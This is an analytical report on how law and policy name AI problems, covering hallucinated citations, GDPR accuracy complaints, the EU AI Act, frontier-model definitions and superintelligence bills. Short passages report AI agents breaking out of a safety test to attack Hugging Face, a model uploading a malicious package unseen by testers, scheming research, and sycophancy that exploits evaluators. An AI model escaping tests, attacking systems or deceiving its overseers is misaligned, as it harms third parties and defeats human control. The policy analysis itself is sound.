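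At the start of the order, Castel describes the citations as "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations". The American judge in the "AI mishap" case and the English judges in the CPS case used similar words, "fictitious" and "non-existent". All these words describe the citation, which suits a court because a judge can establish that a case doesn't exist by looking for it in the law reports, but would need expert evidence to decide what had happened inside a language model.

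Three rulings are far too few to show how judges usually write, but it may be significant that in the English examples "hallucinated" came from the CPS, when it had to explain itself to the High Court in July 2026. A party in that position has a reason to prefer a word that attributes the error to the machine. If this is a common tactic, it does not seem to work well, since courts have kept asking what the lawyer did to check.

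### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main public list of such rulings. Vaquill AI, a company that writes about legal technology, reports that the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) give earlier totals.

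| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| June 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |

The list grew about seventeenfold in less than a year and a half. Charlotin was adding roughly one case a day in May 2025 and roughly five a day between June and October 2026. Some of this growth may be because lawyers now know where to report a case and judges know what to look for. The total also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

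Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, usually an invented citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. An allegation alone is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The list leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI, so it can't show whether fake citations as a whole have become more common.

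These criteria make the database a poor guide to the words judges use. A ruling that refers only to "fictitious authorities" can still appear under the title *AI Hallucination Cases*. But the title may affect how courts write in future. Charlotin notes that several decisions have mentioned the database, and Vaquill AI quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describing the database's author. A judge who wants to show that the problem is widespread will probably cite the database, and citing it by title puts the word "hallucination" in the ruling.

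### A complaint about accuracy

European complainants have targeted a developer instead of a user. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data protection regulator about OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports noyb's allegation that the chatbot's hallucinations broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in several ways.

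A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway, had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

News reports called the answer a hallucination. In its complaint, noyb (2025) objected to processing of personal data that results in "inaccurate outputs", and relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. The EU adopted that rule years before ChatGPT existed. The rule also avoids most arguments about terminology. If a chatbot wrongly calls somebody a murderer, the statement is inaccurate whether the model guessed it, learned it from a false report or copied it faithfully from a web page.

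Deciding on a remedy is harder than describing the problem. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to stop it producing inaccurate results. An ordinary company can correct a customer's record, but a language model may contain no record of Holmen as a murderer. It generated that claim once and might generate a different falsehood another time.

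OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, noyb also links the end of these false statements to search, because ChatGPT now looks people up when a user asks who they are. The change therefore seems to have stopped this falsehood before any regulator ruled on it. Search may not remove the underlying tendency to make false statements, so a regulator would still have to decide whether better answers satisfy the accuracy rule.

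The accuracy rule gave Holmen a clear legal argument, but no regulator had ruled on it by November 2026. The case had moved from Norway to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which became the lead authority, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

### Defamation

Someone in Holmen's position might also consider suing for defamation, which is broadly the publication of a false statement that damages a person's reputation. noyb pointed to similar falsehoods about an Australian mayor, whom ChatGPT had linked to a bribery scandal, and a German journalist, whom it had described as a child abuser. Defamation law exists to deal with such accusations, and a claimant doesn't need a new name for them.

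But a defamation claim can fail where an accuracy complaint might succeed. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the answer falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about false output and the journalist's own discovery that the claim was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown the required fault by OpenAI or any damage that would justify compensation.

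In this ruling, public talk about hallucination comes closest to affecting who is responsible. If most people know that chatbots make things up, a company can more easily argue that nobody should have believed a particular answer. That argument depends on a clear warning, though, and a warning that answers "may be false" is at least as clear as one that mentions hallucinations.

The journalist in that case was also an unusually careful reader. A much better test would be a case where an employer asked a chatbot about a job applicant and quietly rejected them, because the employer might believe the answer and the applicant might never find out.

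### "Delusional" outputs

In December 2025, a group of American officials used another word, "delusional". Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reports that attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can usually sue companies that break its consumer laws. They expressed "serious concerns about the rise in sycophantic and delusional outputs", as quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*, and about reports of disturbing conversations between chatbots and children.

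According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), "sycophantic" refers to a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, including by adapting its answers to exploit the people who evaluate it. This is a known risk of training on human ratings, so the term directs attention to the developer's decisions.

"Delusional" is less clear. In psychiatry a delusion is a firmly held false belief, so the word could mean either output that expresses such a belief or output that encourages one in the user. The attorneys general seem to have been worried at least partly about effects on users. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) refers to conversations that led to mental health struggles, self-harm and violence. A standard hallucination benchmark would be little use for finding this problem,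 because a chatbot could answer every question in SimpleQA correctly and still tell a frightened user that the neighbours are probably spying on them.

Thornton's objection to "hallucination" also applies to "delusional", perhaps more strongly, because it is already a common insult. The attorneys general wrote partly to protect people with mental health problems, but they described the product with a word that others have used against many of those people.

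The letter's legal claims were more conventional than its vocabulary. Fox Rothschild explains that the attorneys general relied on existing state laws, which require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. They also argued that such outputs could be "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. The companies had to make their products lawful at the design stage and keep monitoring them after release. For a claim like this, a lawyer would get more use from NIST's statement that false output is a natural result of the design than from anything NIST wrote about terminology.

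The Verge Today reports that the companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond. The letter threatened legal action but imposed no penalty, so it is evidence of how the attorneys general interpret their laws, not of how a court would apply them.

### New words and older duties

In each of these examples, the person or company that has to answer is the one to whom an existing duty applies.

| Example | Words for the output | Duty | Who has to answer |
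|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Non-existent, fake | Check what you file and be honest with the court | Two lawyers and their firm |
| noyb's complaint for Holmen | Inaccurate | Keep personal data accurate | OpenAI |
| The attorneys general's letter | Sycophantic, delusional | Warn users and do not market defective products | AI companies |
| NIST's profile | Confabulation | None, since the profile is voluntary | Nobody |

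Swapping the terms in the table would not change its last column. Castel could have called the citations hallucinated and still penalised the lawyers, because Rule 11 applies to whoever presents a document to the court. Holmen could have complained of a confabulation, and the regulator would still have to ask whether the statement was accurate. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that "hallucination" lets companies avoid legal responsibility. OpenAI was not sanctioned in *Mata* because it had filed nothing in court, and it won against Walters mainly on ordinary questions of belief, fault and damage.

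The word may have had a subtler effect by making the problem famous. In early 2023 a lawyer could somewhat plausibly claim not to know that a chatbot might invent a case. By 2026 that excuse was very weak, partly because so many news stories had used the same memorable term. Public awareness of the risk makes a careless lawyer look worse, because the mistake was easy to foresee, but it can help a company argue that its users had fair warning. The stories themselves probably raised most of this awareness, and they would have been almost as memorable with "fake cases" in the headline.

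Courts could provide a better test, because lawyers were misquoting and occasionally inventing authorities long before they had chatbots. Charlotin's list leaves those cases out. Researchers could collect them and compare the penalties with those in chatbot cases, allowing for how honest each lawyer was when caught, to see whether judges treat an invented citation differently when a machine wrote it. Even a clear difference might be a response to the machine rather than to the word "hallucinated", so they would also have to separate rulings that use that word from those that use "fictitious".

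## Alignment, safety and frontier AI in legislation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the word "alignment" in at least two places, with different meanings and different legal force. The phrase that Jha and colleagues criticise, "alignment with human intent", is in a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

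The European Commission's *Recital 110* says that general-purpose AI models could pose systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. It says "international approaches" have identified several that need attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words are in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the British summit in November 2023, a month before negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The drafters seem to have copied a diplomatic compromise into the recital without settling what it meant.

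The other use is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, which lists the documents that developers must keep. For models with systemic risk, these include, where applicable, a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment means a training step, as in the InstructGPT paper. The requirement is binding, but developers only have to describe their alignment training, so they could meet it even if the model behaves badly.

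Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The article ties these duties to risks, not to alignment.

### Does the Act leave auditors guessing?

The Act mandates an assessment of systemic risks, not an alignment audit, and Recital 110 lists discrimination and self-replication separately. Jha and colleagues complain, however, that the Act gives policymakers who mandate alignment audits no principled way to choose between very different tests, such as one for demographic bias and one for a model's ability to copy itself.

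They also quote a passage about "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" as if it concerned such audits. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows that the passage is about whether a model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk.

They are right that "human intent" is ambiguous. If a model helps a thief break into a bank's computers, it follows the thief's intent but goes against its developer's. The recital doesn't specify whose intent counts. Specifying that wouldn't be enough either, since a system can follow its developer's intent and still hurt bystanders, as Khlaaf pointed out with the self-driving car. The Act avoids most of this problem by requiring developers to look for harms.

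In its questions and answers about the Act, the European Commission restates the recital as "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". This wording omits the word "alignment", but the developer's duties are the same.

### Turning the phrase into tasks

Article 55 is short, so most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says developers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. According to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer must write a safety and security framework before releasing a model, identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them with simulations and adversarial tests, and decide whether they are acceptable before going further.

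Every signatory to the Code has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible source, alongside deception and self-replication. Discrimination is among the other risks that a developer must consider but may conclude are not systemic for its model. This largely answers the question that Jha and colleagues raised. A signatory has to examine loss of control, including self-replication, but whether it has to test for demographic bias depends on the risks it identifies.

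An appendix to the Code also lists tendencies that developers should look for. It distinguishes misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, and both from discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. It also includes a tendency to "hallucinate", in quotation marks, so the two main contested terms in this history appear on the same list.

The Code also partly settles whose intent matters. Signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. An official can compare the model's behaviour with this description, which is roughly the fixed target that Großmann wanted. But developers set the target themselves, and a developer that expected very little of its model could easily meet it.

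### From foundation models to general-purpose models

In drafting the Act, legislators regulated nearly the same thing under two names within a year, which allows a comparison rare in this subject.

Researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Such models generally learn by self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word, without human labels. The researchers wanted a name for the model's role as an unfinished base for other products. Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that such models were castles in the air, with no foundation at all.

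The Act's first draft did not cover general-purpose models, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes. EU governments added "general purpose AI systems" to their version in December 2022. In June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, the European Parliament adopted a version with separate duties for foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The final text instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

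That change in the definition could matter in principle. A developer might argue that it had designed a model only for writing code, which would carry some weight under the Parliament's definition, but the final definition depends on what the model can do. In practice the two definitions cover much the same systems, and lawyers treat them that way. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) gives "foundation models" as an example of general-purpose models.

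The duties changed much more than the definition did.

| Subject | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risks | Every foundation model: identify and reduce them | Only models with systemic risk: assess and mitigate them |
| Technical documents | Every foundation model | Every general-purpose model, with an exemption for some open ones |
| Energy | Use standards that reduce consumption | Record consumption |
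| Training data and copyright | Generative models: summarise the copyrighted material used | Every general-purpose model: summarise the training content and have a copyright policy |
| Registration | Every foundation model, in an EU database | Notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |

The Parliament's text would have required the developer of a modest language model to reduce the model's risks, but these provisions of the final Act do not. The negotiators made that change by adding a second tier for models with systemic risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can change the criteria, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

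The new name did not create the stricter tier. Spain, which was chairing the governments' side of the talks, had already floated stricter rules for "very capable foundation models" in October 2023. France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for foundation models in general. The negotiators could have used either term in the final bargain, and the threshold would have had the same effect. The new name doesn't explain the copyright and energy duties either, which apply regardless of the threshold. Rights holders and companies had lobbied over what developers should disclose, and that lobbying didn't depend on which term was used.

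The term "general-purpose" still determines who has to keep documents, and its boundaries are vague. Recital 98, quoted in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), suggests that models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training) and were trained with a large amount of self-supervision. White & Case ask how much extra training turns one general-purpose model into a new one. In July 2025 the Commission answered mostly with more numerical thresholds. Its guidelines treat the use of more than 10²³ operations in training as a sign of a general-purpose model if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The guidelines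 leave some room for judgement, since a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training passed the threshold.

### Where the frontier came from

"Frontier AI" became a policy term over about four months in 2023. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which applied the term to highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September, the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in October it published a definition of the term for the Bletchley summit.

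These definitions drew different boundaries:

- For Anderljung and colleagues, a frontier model had to be potentially dangerous.
- The companies' forum meant models that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, no existing model qualifies.
- The British government meant general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. A model could qualify on the day of its release and drop out a year later without changing.

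EU legislators took up the idea of a frontier in the AI Act under the name "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the leading general-purpose models, which is close to the British definition.

A definition like this is hard to enforce, because a developer may not know in advance whether its model will match the best ones. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, avoids the problem by defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Under the bill, a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", the phrase that the European negotiators had dropped two years earlier.

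All frontier developers in California must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

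New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It also used the term "frontier model" and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but added that the computing must have cost over $100 million. It covered cheaper models too if their makers had trained them on a frontier model's output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold for the largest developers. Those developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Within a few months, the two states had defined "frontier model" differently, and lobbying and negotiation, rather than a better understanding of the term, had narrowed the gap.

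The reverse comparison is even more useful. American officials and legislators have drawn a line at 10²⁶ operations under several names:

| Text | Name for the models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Covered models (also costing over $100 million) | Newsom vetoed it |
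| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| US Senate bill S. 2938, 2025 | Advanced artificial intelligence systems | Not law |

The entry for S. 2938 is based on Congress Docket's summary. Under SB 1047, developers of covered models would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and could have faced lawsuits over serious harm. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest models might give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a bill with the same computing threshold. Its lighter duties explain his change of mind much better than the switch from "covered" to "frontier" does.

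### Helfrich's objection

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Helfrich argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. "Frontier" recalls the American frontier, where settlers treated inhabited land as empty and their own advance as destiny. Helfrich also objects that the term suits the companies that call themselves the frontier, because it turns attention to hypothetical future dangers and away from the harm existing systems do.

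Drafters can defend having a threshold, but that defence doesn't justify the word "frontier". It would be absurd to require every student with a language model to publish a catastrophic-risk framework, and 10²⁶ is at least a number that a developer can calculate before training starts. SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title, but the term it defined for the models it regulated was "covered model". Legislators could accept Helfrich's first objection and use "covered model" throughout, including in the title, and lose only a little prestige.

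Her second objection is more serious, and changing the word wouldn't meet it. If a company's hiring software wrongly rejected thousands of disabled applicants, SB 53's framework for catastrophic risk wouldn't cover it, however much computing the model had used, because nobody would have been killed or injured and the cause isn't on the definition's list. Years of talk about the "frontier" may have led legislators to write that definition, and the timing fits. But they also wanted a bill that the governor, who had just vetoed a stronger one, would sign, and a narrow list of disasters was easier to agree on. Separating these explanations would require checking drafts and lobbyists' letters to see whether anyone proposed covering discrimination and was told that it wasn't a frontier risk.

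A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as the frontier moves. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass 10²⁶ operations in training, while better training methods may produce dangerous models below that threshold. To account for this, California's law requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

### Superintelligence, in four definitions

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. It faces long odds in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo,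 2026) reports that legislators in Britain had a bill with a similar aim.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence in the usual sense would surpass artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that matches human reasoning. Descriptions of what the Casar-Sanders bill would ban vary, and a second federal bill, S. 2938, has its own definition of superintelligence.

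| Source | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sponsors' announcement | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments |
| Sponsors' summary | Systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Cappelletti's report | Systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
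| S. 2938, as summarised by Congress Docket | Systems capable of long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, among other traits |

The first wording is from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the second is from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The word "match" greatly widens the ban, because it would cover artificial general intelligence, which several companies openly say they are trying to build. If the ban covered only systems that surpass people, those companies could still build it, provided they were able to stop there.

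The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" these capabilities. Biden's order had used almost the same phrase for dual-use models. This wording prevents a developer from escaping the ban by switching a capability off, but it makes whether the ban applies depend on how other people might modify the model later.

S. 2938 would make superintelligence a subject of study, whereas the other bill would attach prison sentences to it. The text on congress.wiki describes a federal programme that would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and propose ways to oversee it, including possible nationalisation.

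The part of the Sanders and Casar bill with the most immediate effect would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a test that doesn't use the usual meaning of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of the term, which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with six listed. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

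Reason argues that this would outlaw leading models already in use. That is hard to deny, because the sponsors' own press release states that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Supporters might answer that outlawing such models is the purpose. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement cited an attack on the company Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which had broken out of a safety test. But if the bill targets models like those, "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what it bans. People who support the bill because they fear a machine cleverer than everyone may not realise that it would also ban products they use at work.

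Six days after the bill was unveiled, President Trump ordered federal departments to call AI "superintelligence". If Congress passed the bill, an official who had followed that order by renaming a mail-sorting program would not be committing a crime, because a court would apply the bill's definition regardless of the program's label.

### What it would mean to keep control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Britain plans to seek an international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. "Control" is easier to translate and to support than "alignment", and doesn't commit anyone to a view about a model's goals. The word already appears in the Code of Practice, SB 53 and Recital 110.

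People can control a system by being able to switch it off, approving its important actions in advance, or understanding it well enough to know when to step in. They can have one of these kinds of control without the others. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package during a test, Anthropic's staff could presumably have stopped it at any moment, but they didn't know that it was attacking real systems. Wiener worried about this problem in 1960.

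The word "always" is also difficult to apply. A car's automatic emergency brake works because it acts before the driver can object, and few people would call that a loss of human control. The principle will need rules on which decisions a machine may take alone and whether the human in charge is the user, the developer or a government. Negotiators may prefer to leave these questions open, as they did at Bletchley, because more governments will sign a vague text.

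### One model under all of them

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good model for comparing these definitions because Meta disclosed how it trained it. A common estimate of training computing is

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is also the figure Meta reports.

| Definition | Does Llama 3.1 405B fall under it? |
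|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Presumably yes, at nearly four times the threshold |
| Frontier model (California and New York) | No, at well under half the threshold |
| Frontier AI (UK, 2023) | Probably on release, and certainly not now |
| Superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Very unlikely, though "match" across a "broad range" of tasks leaves room for argument |
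| System with a precursor characteristic (same bill) | Probably yes |
| AI under human control (UK, 2026) | Depends on whose control |

The likely precursor is deception. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, included a Llama model among those that could scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. The paper's title calls these systems frontier models, but the Llama model doesn't meet the definition in California's law.

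Control is unclear because Meta published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who runs a copy can switch that copy off, but Meta cannot recall the thousands of copies others have downloaded. The model is old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. A university that still kept it on a server would have no duties under SB 53, but would probably be breaking the law under the Sanders and Casar bill by possessing the model.
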